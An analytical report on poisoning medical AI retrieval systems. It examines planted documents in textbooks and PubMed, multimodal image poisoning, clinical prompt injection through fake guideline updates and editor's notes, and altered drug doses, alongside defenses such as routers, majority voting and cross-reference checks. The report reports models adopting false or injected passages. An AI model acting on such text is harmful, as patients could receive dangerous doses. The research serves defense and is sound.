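| Design | P(write) | P(retrieved, given written) | P(adopted, given retrieved) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web and journals, ranked by similarity | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| The same sources, ranked by trust as well | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
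| Allowlist that includes some user-submitted pages | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Closed corpus of labels and guidelines | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The closed corpus lowers the attacker's chance of success from 36% to 0.4%, entirely by reducing P(write). If the false passage gets in anyway, that chance is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, the same as on the open web. An allowlist also reduces P(write), but by less, because some of its sites accept outside submissions. Ranking by trust affects retrieval but doesn't stop an attacker from publishing.

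P(write) for curated sources is the most important number in the case for restriction, and it also has the least experimental support. Researchers can test retrieval and adoption in a private copy of a database, but they cannot ethically try to plant a wrong dose in a real drug label, so they have to estimate P(write) from what is known about editing and approval procedures.

### Planted documents in textbooks, StatPearls and PubMed

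Xian and colleagues tested whether the quality of a medical collection affects retrieval once the collection contains a false document. They used three collections that earlier researchers had assembled for medical RAG: about 126,000 passages from 18 textbooks, about 301,000 passages from StatPearls, and a random sample of about 2 million of PubMed's 23.9 million abstracts.

They combined each collection with three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content, giving 225 combinations. The retrievers used encoders for general, scientific and biomedical text. The 7,663 questions came from medical examinations and from datasets about biomedical research. The planted content included invented diagnoses, invented personal details and false statements on general topics. Most of it had little to do with the medical question, which made the test hard for the attacker.

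For each question, the team inserted a document that closely matched the question and checked whether the retriever ranked it in the top two results. The retriever did so for 58% to 100% of the questions, depending on the combination. Counting only first place lowered the rates slightly. Across the 75 combinations for each collection, the published rates average about 87% for the textbooks and 83% for both StatPearls and the PubMed sample.

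The textbooks, the smallest and probably the most carefully edited collection, did no better than the others. The comparison between StatPearls and PubMed calls for some caution because more than half of their published figures are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for collections so different in size and content. The retrievers date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

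The encoder Contriever placed genuine textbook passages about 70° from the questions they were supposed to answer, and an angle of 90° means that the encoder treats two texts as unrelated. This leaves a lot of room for a poisoned document to match the question more closely. Careful editing does not close the gap, because textbook authors write to explain a subject and do not try to echo the wording of every question a reader might ask.

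An attacker does not need to know the exact wording of a question. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions in a test on the textbook collection, 32 of the 45 success rates were still at least 80%, although the lowest was 52%. GPT-4 also wrote 100 new questions of the kind doctors might commonly ask, and the planted documents reached the top results for about 92% of them in the PubMed sample. Xian and colleagues argue that medical questions are easy to anticipate because they follow standard patterns.

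Their case for assuming that an attacker could insert the documents is much weaker. They argue that an attacker could add false information to PubMed because it is publicly accessible, but public access only lets people read it. To add an abstract, an attacker would normally have to publish an article in a journal that PubMed covers, and changing a textbook would require getting past its authors and publisher. The experiment sets P(write) to 1 for all three collections, although this is the value on which they differ most. It also doesn't measure whether a model would adopt the false content after retrieving it.

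Vetting controls what enters a corpus, but if a false passage gets in, a hospital cannot assume that passages from excellent sources will crowd it out.

Xian and colleagues also proposed a filter for new documents, which would act on P(write). The operator collects clean documents on the questions that need protection. The filter measures how far each new document's vector lies from the clean ones, allowing for how those vectors normally vary, and flags the outliers. It caught nearly all of the planted documents in most tests, and more than 95% of those from the *PoisonedRAG* attack. The threshold they chose also flags about one in twenty of the clean reference documents, so someone would have to keep reviewing false alarms. The filter would probably miss a genuine methotrexate label with "weekly" changed to "daily", since the change would hardly move the vector.

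### Attackers who do not know the questions

More recent work drops the assumption that an attacker can predict what users will ask. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that retrieve images together with text. A doctor submits a chest X-ray or a picture of a tissue sample, the system finds similar images in its database, and the model reads the reports attached to them.

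Medical images of one type look alike, so their vectors form dense clusters. An image near the center of a cluster closely matches many images that doctors have yet to submit. Yang and colleagues exploited this by planting one slightly altered image, with a misleading report, for each of 40 clusters. The planted entries made up less than 1% of each database. The reports contained plausible misjudgments, such as the wrong severity for a finding, because the models tended to reject or correct obvious errors.

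The attack lowered average performance by 8.78% compared with the same systems using clean databases. The tests covered five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on tasks such as answering questions about images and writing radiology reports. Filters that looked for unusual images, unusual text or mismatches between the two had little effect on how often the planted entries appeared.

The damage is much smaller than in *PoisonedRAG*, where the attackers knew the questions, and less specific. Making a system somewhat worse at reading X-rays would not help an attacker who wants it to tell patients to take methotrexate every day. The method also relies on image similarity, so its success does not carry over directly to a tool that searches drug labels. The attack does show that keeping users' questions private is not a complete defense.

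The attacker also needed a sample of material similar to the database, which Yang and colleagues suggest an attacker could get by questioning the system repeatedly. This would hardly be necessary for guidelines and drug labels, because anyone can read most of them online. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers placed the false entries in the database themselves, so a closed corpus might still have kept an outsider from adding them.

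### An invented disease in blogs, preprints and a journal

Restricting retrieval works best against false text that anyone could have published. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which they attributed to computer screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server. The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that its contents were made up.

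By April 2024 several chatbots were presenting bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that mentioned discolored eyelids but not bixonimania. It is unclear how much the chatbots relied on live search and how much on their training data. The answers appeared within a few weeks of the posts, which suggests that live search played a part, since developers usually take longer than that to train and release a model.

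Some scientists also cited the preprints, apparently without reading them. One citation appeared in an article about dark skin around the eyes in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The editor-in-chief retracted the article on March 30, 2026. *Retraction* (2026), published under the names of Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including "one reference to a fictitious disease", which it does not name. The authors disagreed with the decision. In the roughly two years after the hoax began, a claim from a blog had entered the peer-reviewed literature, though only as a reference.

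A closed corpus of guidelines and drug labels would have kept all of this out, because no guideline panel or regulator had any reason to mention bixonimania. A doctor who asked about the disease would have received the correct answer, that the sources contained nothing on it.

An allowlist would have worked only if the operator had chosen the sites carefully. Excluding blogs and preprint servers would have blocked the original texts. But *Cureus* articles generally appear in PubMed Central, as the journal's notice does, so a system allowed to search the National Library of Medicine's entire site could still have retrieved the article.

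Ranking by trust works least well when a doctor asks about the disease by name. No trusted source discusses bixonimania, so the preprints have few relevant passages to outrank and may reach the top results even with a fairly high α. Ranking by trust would help more with a general question about dark eyelids, which plenty of trusted passages cover.

### Moderated and unmoderated sources

An operator who wants more than a handful of curated sources needs a rule for deciding which others are acceptable. Alber and colleagues developed one to study the poisoning of training data, the text a model learns from before anyone uses it. They asked whether outsiders could upload misinformation to each part of The Pile, a large public collection of such text, if someone assembled it again today.

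They classed 7 of the 22 parts as "vulnerable" because these lacked well-structured human moderation, such as peer review, expert verification or government vetting. The seven were two broad collections of web pages, the code-sharing site GitHub, the discussion sites Hacker News and Stack Exchange, and two collections of user-submitted subtitles. The other 15 parts, classed as "stable", included PubMed abstracts, PubMed Central articles, US patents and European Parliament documents.

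Most of the medical content in The Pile comes from the two PubMed collections, but a significant amount comes from web pages. Amplyfi's *Data poisoning*, a company blog post that summarizes the study, reports that 27.4% of medical concepts come from vulnerable parts of the dataset.

This test of moderation is too lenient for a medical search tool. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as stable because volunteers moderate it, though they acknowledged that vandalism of less popular articles may escape notice. They also counted arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators screen submissions for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism. A well-written paper with a false methotrexate schedule could pass that screening. Project Gutenberg, a library of books published before 1919, is stable because nobody can now alter the original texts, but much of its medical advice would be dangerous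 to follow. An operator who used the "stable" category as an allowlist would admit all three sources, and so would also need to check whether a competent reviewer had assessed the medical claims, and how recently.

Restricting retrieval does not prevent attacks on a model's training data. According to Amplyfi, the study also found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made harmful answers significantly more likely, and that RAG was not enough to correct a model that had learned from corrupted text. The three-factor formula covers only retrieved passages. A model could also give the wrong methotrexate schedule because it had learned it in training, even with an accurate drug label in the prompt.

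### Why one open entry point is enough

An attack on a particular question can succeed with only a few passages, so cutting the open share of a collection from 27.4% to 2.7% would not remove nine-tenths of the risk. Five passages sufficed in *PoisonedRAG*, and even a very small open section has room for that many.

What matters is whether the attacker can find a way in. Suppose a system has n sources, and let p₁ to pₙ be the attacker's chance of getting a false passage into each of them. If these chances are independent, then

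P(write) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If an attacker has an illustrative one-in-a-thousand chance of writing to each of ten curated sources, P(write) is about 1%, the value for the closed corpus in the earlier table. Adding a single preprint server where the attacker has a 50% chance of success raises P(write) to about 50%. With the same retrieval and adoption rates as before, the chance that the system gives the wrong methotrexate schedule rises from 0.4% to about 20%. The result would be the same even if the preprint server held less than 1% of the system's text.

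The same formula explains why cleaning up most of a collection may achieve little. With 20 open sites at 50% each, the attacker is almost certain to get into at least one. Removing 19 of them takes a lot of work and still leaves a 50% chance. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming independence, because an attacker can choose the easiest source. P(write) is therefore at least the highest individual chance, however strict the other sources are.

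Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success within one kind of source. If a journal had a 5% chance of accepting a particular false article, an attacker who tried 20 such journals in turn would succeed about 64% of the time. This is a reason to be wary of treating peer review as equivalent to curation when a system searches thousands of journals. An attacker trying to change an approved drug's label has no comparable series of chances, because they would have to convince a single regulator that has their earlier submissions on file.

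A small open section is still easier to supervise, because a hospital can ask a pharmacist to read 50 new documents a month but not 50,000. Size also matters if the attacker cannot predict the questions, because the planted text then has to cover many possible ones. In the image experiments by Yang and colleagues, planted entries appeared among the retrieved results more often as their share of the database grew, and almost always once that share reached 8%. An attacker who only wants to change the answer about methotrexate needs very little text.

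## What happens when a false passage does get into a trusted corpus

Suppose a methotrexate label with "daily" in place of "weekly" has passed vetting and entered a closed corpus. The retriever will probably select the passage, so whether the doctor gets a dangerous answer depends on adoption, the last factor in the three-part formula. The earlier illustration set adoption at 50% for every design, but the true figure may be higher for a curated corpus, because its text reads like sound clinical advice and the operator usually tells the model to rely on it.

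### Professional style and stated source

A false passage can seem credible because it reads like clinical writing or because the prompt attributes it to a body such as the FDA. An altered drug label has both advantages. The effect of each needs separate evidence, because an attacker can imitate clinical style anywhere but can get a genuine source name only from a trusted corpus.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarizes a study that Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The team gave language models false medical claims in three kinds of text, which HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* lists as social-media discussions, real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, and 300 simulated cases that physicians had validated. HealthExec reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts,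 while Mount Sinai's release reports nine models and over a million prompts.

Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% of the time in discharge notes. Science-Based Medicine gives a rate of 9% for social-media text. Eyal Klang, the study's corresponding author, told HealthExec that a claim's wording influenced the models more than its correctness did.

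Style probably explains only part of that gap, because the two sets also differed in content. According to AARC's *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026), the social-media material consisted of common health myths, whereas the team had made up the recommendations in the discharge notes. A model's training data probably contains many rebuttals of a popular myth but none of a recommendation invented for an experiment.

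HealthManagement's account of the study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, reports that models accepted false claims more often when the wording appealed to an authority, and less often with most of the other rhetorical framings. But an appeal to authority inside a claim is different from a source name that the retrieval software attaches to a passage. A direct test of the source name's effect would show models the same passage twice, attributed once to a drug label and once to a blog post, and compare their answers.

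Some attackers make their text look authoritative. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested clinical prompt injection, in which the attacker's text is meant to steer the model's behavior, not just state a false fact. The retrieved documents included a poisoned "guideline update", an urgent notice of a new hospital policy, an invented editor's note and old advice presented as the latest. Every test began with the poisoned document already in the prompt, so the reported rates measure harm after retrieval.

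In tests of 13 models without added defenses, 2% to 64% of answers to these documents could have caused serious harm, depending on the model, and 53% to 92% were at least moderately misleading. The four models with the highest rates of serious harm had all been tuned for medicine, which suggests that medical training alone does not keep a model from relying on false medical text. In a small check in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no seriously harmful answers in 64 cases each, but 41% and 55% of their answers, respectively, were at least moderately misleading.

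These rates are rough. A language model graded the answers, and other graders that Lee and colleagues tried disagreed with it about serious harm in roughly a quarter of cases. The experiment shows that models often follow false text presented as official. But the main results pool ten kinds of manipulation, including altered doses and hidden warnings, so they do not show how much the official presentation contributes.

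### Altered doses from a reference work

An older experiment is closer to the methotrexate case because its false passages began as genuine pages from a curated source. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, took drug information from UpToDate and generated 249 questions with answers in milligrams. They then multiplied the dose in the text by factors from 0.1 to 10 and checked whether the model gave the altered figure or its own. Five other sets of questions covered subjects such as news and sports records.

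One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. The correct figure on the page was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page. It answered 45 mg when the page was changed to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the page was changed to 300 mg. More generally, the further a figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. An attacker would therefore do better with a plausible error than an absurd one.

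Across all six subjects, GPT-4o gave the document's false answer in 61% of the cases where it had answered correctly without the document, and Claude Opus did so in 31%. Both models are now well out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. Models also adopted the document's answer more often when their confidence in their own answer was lower, and this pattern is more likely to hold for newer models.

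The danger of taking methotrexate daily is a standard warning in medication safety. A current model has probably read it many times, which gives it some protection against a false passage recommending daily doses. It has no such protection for new or rarely used drugs, which are the ones doctors most need the system to look up. Even for the ordinary drugs in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered only 58% of dose questions correctly from memory, compared with 86% when it had the correct page.

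The prompt also affects how often a model adopts a false passage. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to use only the supplied text, with a loose one that invited it to apply its own judgment. The model followed the document less often under the loose prompt. Operators of closed systems have good reason to prefer strict instructions, which discourage the model from inventing an answer. But they also require it to disregard what it knows about methotrexate when the label is wrong, so an operator who trusts the corpus completely may remove the last check on it.

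### Subtle errors in medical evidence

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) presents a larger and more recent test of false passages that are hard to recognize. The test uses multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and from a harder set called MedReason. For each question, the language model Kimi-k2.5 wrote a misleading passage meant to favor one particular wrong option.

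Each passage had to survive three checks. Software confirmed that it had a suitable length and format and kept the clinical details of the question. A model then checked that it contained a plausible error and not an obvious contradiction. Finally, three separate model judgments assessed whether the passage was subtle but wrong, and the team kept it only if at least two agreed. This left 2,400 passages for the MedQA questions and 241 for the harder ones. (Another part of the benchmark corrupts a chain of reasoning instead of a retrieved passage.)

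A medically trained reviewer who had played no part in the project then examined a sample, including 28 passages from each of four families, without seeing the model judges' votes.

| Family | What the passage does | Error rated hard to spot | Fully supports a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated guideline | Presents superseded advice as a basis for the answer | 0% | 93% |
| Look-alike disease | Steers the reader toward a clinically similar condition | 86% | 68% |
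| Reversed contraindication | Reverses advice on when a treatment is unsafe | 93% | 93% |
| Subtle distractor | Selects facts that favor a wrong option | 82% | 75% |

The reversed contraindications did best on both measures. They are also the family nearest to the altered methotrexate label, since a small change reverses the meaning of otherwise normal text. The outdated guidelines were much easier to spot, perhaps because many of them carried an old date. (Genuine guidance that has gone out of date is a separate problem, with no attacker involved.)

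Only one reviewer checked whether the 112 sampled passages were plausible, hard to see through and supportive of a wrong answer. Of these passages, 58% fully met all three criteria, and another 31% met them at least in part. In 13 of the 196 items in the full sample, which included corrupted reasoning, the poisoned text was defective because it supported the correct answer.

Even so, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% when models accepted the false passages as true. Each question came with a single outside passage, so nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. A model that relies on a closed corpus is in the same position whenever the corpus contains only one passage on a subject.

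Warning the model about unsafe evidence was not enough to restore its accuracy. In one of their prompts, Zhang and colleagues warned the model that retrieved evidence might be outdated or unsafe and told it to use the evidence only if it directly supported an answer. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 55% of the poisoned MedQA questions correctly, compared with 86% when it saw no evidence.

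### A router that can keep the model's own answer

Ignoring the retrieved evidence protects a model from false passages but also deprives it of accurate ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on PubMedQA, which pairs questions about the findings of research papers with genuine abstracts. The model scored 48% from memory and 70% with the abstract. A useful defense has to distinguish these questions from the poisoned ones without labels.

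One solution is a router, a small program that chooses among several answers to the same question. The language model answers first from memory, then from the retrieved passage, after reviewing any reasoning it has been given, and after comparing the passage with what it can recall. A second model checks the original answer using only the question. It also judges whether the passage looks reliable.

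The router estimates how likely each of the five answers is to be correct, using signals such as how far the answers agree and what the judge thought of the passage. If μ_a is the estimated chance that answer a is correct and μ_0 is the same estimate for the answer from memory, the score is

s_a = (μ_a − μ_0) − λσ_a

where σ_a is the uncertainty of the estimate and λ, set to 0.25, determines how heavily uncertainty counts. An alternative replaces the answer from memory only if its score is higher by a set margin and its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise the system keeps the answer from memory. There is one exception. If the judge marks the passage as trustworthy, the router skips this test and picks an answer based on the supplied evidence.

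The table gives accuracy on three of the seven test sets. Astute RAG, an earlier method, reconciles the model's memory with the evidence in the same way for every question.

| Method | Poisoned MedQA questions | Poisoned harder questions | PubMedQA, genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 86.4% | 72.9% | 48.1% |
| Retrieved passage | 54.7% | 34.1% | 69.7% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 64.7% | 54.8% |
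| Router | 88.1% | 68.2% | 70.5% |

The router never led by much in these three columns, but its accuracy didn't collapse in any of them. Its average accuracy over all seven sets was 78.9%, barely above the 78.0% of the best rival, InstructRAG. Its worst result was 69.2%, compared with 54.6% for InstructRAG. On the harder poisoned questions it did slightly worse than the model answering from memory alone, but the difference was only four questions out of 85.

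When the evidence is good, the router loses almost no accuracy, and it matched plain retrieval on PubMedQA. But it makes about 5.8 model calls per question instead of one, which Zhang and colleagues estimate raises the price per thousand questions from $0.87 for a direct answer to $6.94. A hospital could easily afford that, though the doctor might have to wait longer. The router also needs to be trained on questions with known answers before anyone can use it.

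The exception for trustworthy passages is the weak point for a curated corpus. The judge identified about 93% of the poisoned passages, but that test used real abstracts as the reliable evidence and model-written passages as the unreliable evidence, so some of its success may have come from telling the two kinds of writing apart. A genuine methotrexate label with one altered word would read almost exactly like the original. If the judge rated it trustworthy, the router would skip the safety test that protects the model's own answer.

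The router also depends on the model's answer from memory being right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 86% of exam questions correctly from memory but did poorly on research findings. A system would have no remembered answer to use for the dose of a drug approved last month.

### Outvoting a false passage

Retrieving more passages on the same question lets the model compare them. In *ClashEval*, adding four similar documents to the altered one cut GPT-4o's adoption of the false answer from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's from 29% to 24%. But when the main document was correct, the extra documents lowered accuracy on drug questions by 4 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude Opus.

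*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this partial protection into a method called RobustRAG. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a false passage can influence how the model reads the others. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, which may contain a single passage each, and has the model answer from each group alone. In one version, software then extracts the keywords from every answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and keeps those with high counts. The model writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again.

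A false passage can therefore corrupt only its own group's answer, which makes it possible to prove that some questions will be answered correctly whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could prove a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. Their main tests allowed one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

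The guarantee holds only if clean passages that help answer the question outnumber the malicious ones. Irrelevant passages do not count. Xiang and colleagues note that without such a majority, even a human reader could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

Suppose the software retrieves five passages for the methotrexate question, each from a different publisher and each giving the schedule, and an attacker has altered one of them. The model answers once from each passage, giving "weekly" four times and "daily" once. The software keeps "weekly" because it is the majority answer, and the doctor gets the right schedule. The attacker would have to alter three of the five passages to make "daily" the majority answer.

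Now suppose that only one passage in the closed corpus gives the schedule, and the attacker has altered it. The retriever returns five passages, but the other four cover storage, folic acid, blood tests and drug interactions. The system gets no schedule from those four and "daily" from the altered one, so there is no correct answer to outvote the false one. The operator could require the same answer from at least two passages, which would block the false schedule but also every correct answer that appears only once in the corpus.

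The arithmetic is harsher for an altered text than for an added one. If n clean passages answer the question and the attacker adds a false passages, the clean ones win as long as n > a and they all remain among the retrieved results. If the attacker alters a of the original n, each alteration removes a clean vote as well as adding a false one, so the condition becomes

n − a > a, or a < n/2

Two correct passages are enough to outnumber one false passage added to the corpus. If someone instead alters a correct passage, there must have been three to begin with, because the alteration leaves one fewer. Alteration is probably more likely than addition in a well-guarded corpus, since an outsider cannot add a document but an insider can edit an existing one.

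Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on their own benchmark, which supplies one outside passage per question. It answered 81% of the poisoned MedQA questions correctly, fewer than the model answered correctly from memory. On PubMedQA it answered 50% correctly, slightly more than the model did with no evidence. RobustRAG needs most of the retrieved passages to be sound, and here it had no other passages to compare, so these results reflect that requirement more than a flaw in its design.

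Restricting a corpus to curated sources makes a false passage much less likely to get in, but it can also remove the text that would have contradicted one that does. Editors avoid repetition, and operators who clean a corpus remove near-duplicates. A collection that consists of one publisher's handbook may cover each subject on a single page.

### Comparing references that share their evidence

An operator can restore some redundancy by including several separately edited sources, without opening the corpus to the whole literature. UpToDate, DynaMed, the *British National Formulary* and the drug label all have different editors, and each should give the methotrexate schedule. An attacker who altered one would leave the others intact.

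Requiring sources to agree changes the earlier conclusion that every added source gives an attacker another way in. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering the schedule in each of three references. If the system uses whichever passage ranks first, one alteration may be enough, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about three in a thousand. If the system requires two of the three to agree, the attacker must alter two, and the chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, when the attempts are independent.

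The references are probably not independent, because their editors work for different companies but read the same trials, guidelines and labels. Several references may ultimately rely on one label for a dosing schedule. If the chance of a false schedule in that label is also one in a thousand, and the references copy it faithfully, the chance that they all agree on the wrong answer is at least one in a thousand. That is more than 300 times the chance for independent references, and adding a fourth or fifth reference would not reduce it.

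How well comparing references exposes an error depends on where the error began. If someone changes the schedule on one publisher's page, the other references will contradict it. If a manufacturer posts a faulty file, other manufacturers' labels and the handbooks should differ from it. A false result in an influential trial is much harder to catch, because guideline panels, regulators and handbook editors may all have accepted it. Agreement among five references then shows only that they reported the trial accurately.

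Editors add some independent judgment. A specialist who writes about rheumatoid arthritis has seen many patients take methotrexate and would probably question a daily schedule even if the label contained one. This check is strongest for common drugs and familiar errors, and weaker for a rare disease where the evidence comes from one small trial and few editors have treated a patient with the condition.

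An operator can estimate how much its references depend on the same sources by tracing their citations. If three references cite the same drug label for a dose, an error in that label could affect all three, so they count as one source for that kind of error. They still count as three when the error is on one publisher's page. References without detailed citations are harder to count. References with the same owner can also share errors, since a fault in Wolters Kluwer's publishing system could affect both UpToDate and Lexidrug.

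References can also disagree for good reasons. Doctors use methotrexate on different schedules for arthritis and for cancer, one publisher may have updated its page a month before another, and British and American practice sometimes differ. A simple majority vote among sources could suppress the more recent advice. The software has to match the disease, route of administration, patient group and date before it treats two statements as contradictory, and a pharmacist should settle the conflicts that remain.

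The operator can do much of this work before any doctor asks a question. When a new version of a label or handbook page arrives, the operator can compare its doses with those in the other references and hold the page back if a dose has suddenly changed from "weekly" to "daily". This avoids several model calls for each question and gives the pharmacist time to phone the publisher. The main obstacle may be commercial, because the operator needs licenses from competing publishers, and a company that sells an assistant based on its own handbook has little reason to license a rival's.

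## Insider edits and official changes that pass every check

Comparing references can expose an error on one publisher's page, but a hospital that licenses a single handbook has nothing to compare it with and has to trust the publisher. The handbook's text can become wrong without any break-in. An editor may change it against the publisher's wishes, or the publisher may change it because a company paid or someone powerful applied pressure. A public authority may also lawfully revise its own advice on scientific grounds that other experts dispute.

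In each case the system retrieves a genuine page from an approved source, so a doctor who follows the citation will find the same words on the publisher's website.

### Why a digital signature does not help

A digital signature is a number that a publisher computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then run the check

Verify(public key, document, signature)

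which succeeds only if the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If someone changes "weekly" to "daily" in a signed methotrexate label on its way to a hospital, the check fails. If an editor makes the same change before the publisher signs, the check succeeds, because the signature covers whatever text the publisher released.

Restricting the sources also fails against an insider, because it works by denying outsiders write access. An editor who can release changes to the methotrexate page already has that access, so an attack's chance of success in the earlier illustration rises from 0.4% to about 40%.

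Signing offers some protection if a person has to read each change before signing it, because that person acts as a second approver. But a publisher with thousands of pages will probably automate signing.

### An editor acting alone

Suppose a pharmacist on a handbook's staff, angry about losing their job, changes the methotrexate schedule on their last afternoon. A closed corpus that updates from the handbook overnight would contain the false schedule by morning. A thief with the pharmacist's password could make the same change, and the publisher's records would show the pharmacist's name in either case.

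Publishers have little commercial reason to announce unauthorized insider edits, so a lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that they never happen. A publisher will restore the correct text once somebody notices such an edit, but it has no motive to reverse a change it agreed to.

### Prompts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. The software also displayed alerts suggesting what a doctor might do for a patient. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid maker to influence prescribing through this software. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The maker's marketing department paid for the alert and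 helped design it. The settlement identified the maker only as "Pharma Co. X", according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

The department alleged that drug companies also helped design other alerts by selecting the guidelines behind them, setting the criteria for when a doctor would see them, and in some cases drafting the wording. Some of the alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*, citing court documents, reports that the opioid-related system generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019.

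On January 27, 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, with just over $26 million as a criminal fine and forfeiture and about $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil settlement also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company got its software certified by misrepresenting what it could do. The company admitted the opioid scheme, but the other civil claims remain allegations.

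The alerts were fixed messages rather than language model output, but the case closely resembles a paid change in a reference work because doctors saw the text inside a product they already trusted. The choice of guidelines matters most for a curated corpus. A sponsor who could influence which guidelines a company included might bias the system's answers toward a drug without anyone writing a false sentence.

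### The pain guidance that WHO withdrew

Whether a company has influenced a text is often less clear than in Practice Fusion's case. In 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on national policies for controlled medicines such as opioids. WHO (2020) says the guidance was meant to help officials make these medicines available to patients while preventing misuse. In 2012 WHO issued a guideline on drug treatment for children with persisting pain.

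On May 22, 2019, US Representatives Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers published a report alleging that the opioid maker Purdue Pharma had influenced both documents. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the report traced this influence through doctors and organizations with ties to the company. Pain News Network's *WHO Guideline Only Recommends Opioids for Children Who Are Dying* quotes WHO's earlier advice that there was "no need to fear accidental death or dependence" with opioids.

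WHO ordered a review, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *WHO retracts opioid guidance following concerns of pharmaceutical industry influence*. It soon withdrew both documents and gave two reasons in its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019), dated June 14. It was acting "out of an abundance of caution" over perceived conflicts of interest that certain experts had declared, and some of the advice no longer reflected current evidence. A version of the statement published six days later gave new scientific evidence as the reason. Neither reason amounts to accepting that Purdue had shaped the text.

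Palliative-care organizations called the allegation false in IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019). More than five years later, the World Medical Association complained in its *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2024) that WHO had acted without consulting the medical community. The association warned that the revocation would keep some patients from getting proper medication, particularly in countries with no opioid legislation of their own.

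If Clark and Rogers were right, a company's interests influenced official advice for seven or eight years. The palliative-care organizations argued that political pressure led WHO to withdraw sound advice. Whichever account was right, a system that took its pain guidance only from WHO would have adopted the advice and later dropped it. The experts had declared their interests, but disclosure did not settle the dispute.

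### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

A more recent dispute concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In the December 30, 2024 version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency wrote that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing" autism and that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient.

The CDC changed its autism webpage on November 19, 2025, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). The CDC now calls its former statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause of autism. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, will conduct a new assessment of the causes of autism.

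The stated legal reason is the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. An HHS spokesman told CBS News that the update reflected the department's commitment to transparency and "gold standard science". He did not answer questions about who had been involved, according to Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, according to a news report reprinted in POZ, a health magazine. One person quoted in that report said nobody had consulted the CDC's developmental disability group.

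The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" remained, with an asterisk. According to the footnote in an April 2026 copy of the page, the CDC kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, who had voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving that assurance. The footnote changed in July 2026, while Cassidy's committee was considering a nominee to lead the CDC. It now says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but the main text stayed the same. Cassidy called the change a "sign of good faith" (Owermohle, 2026, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website*).

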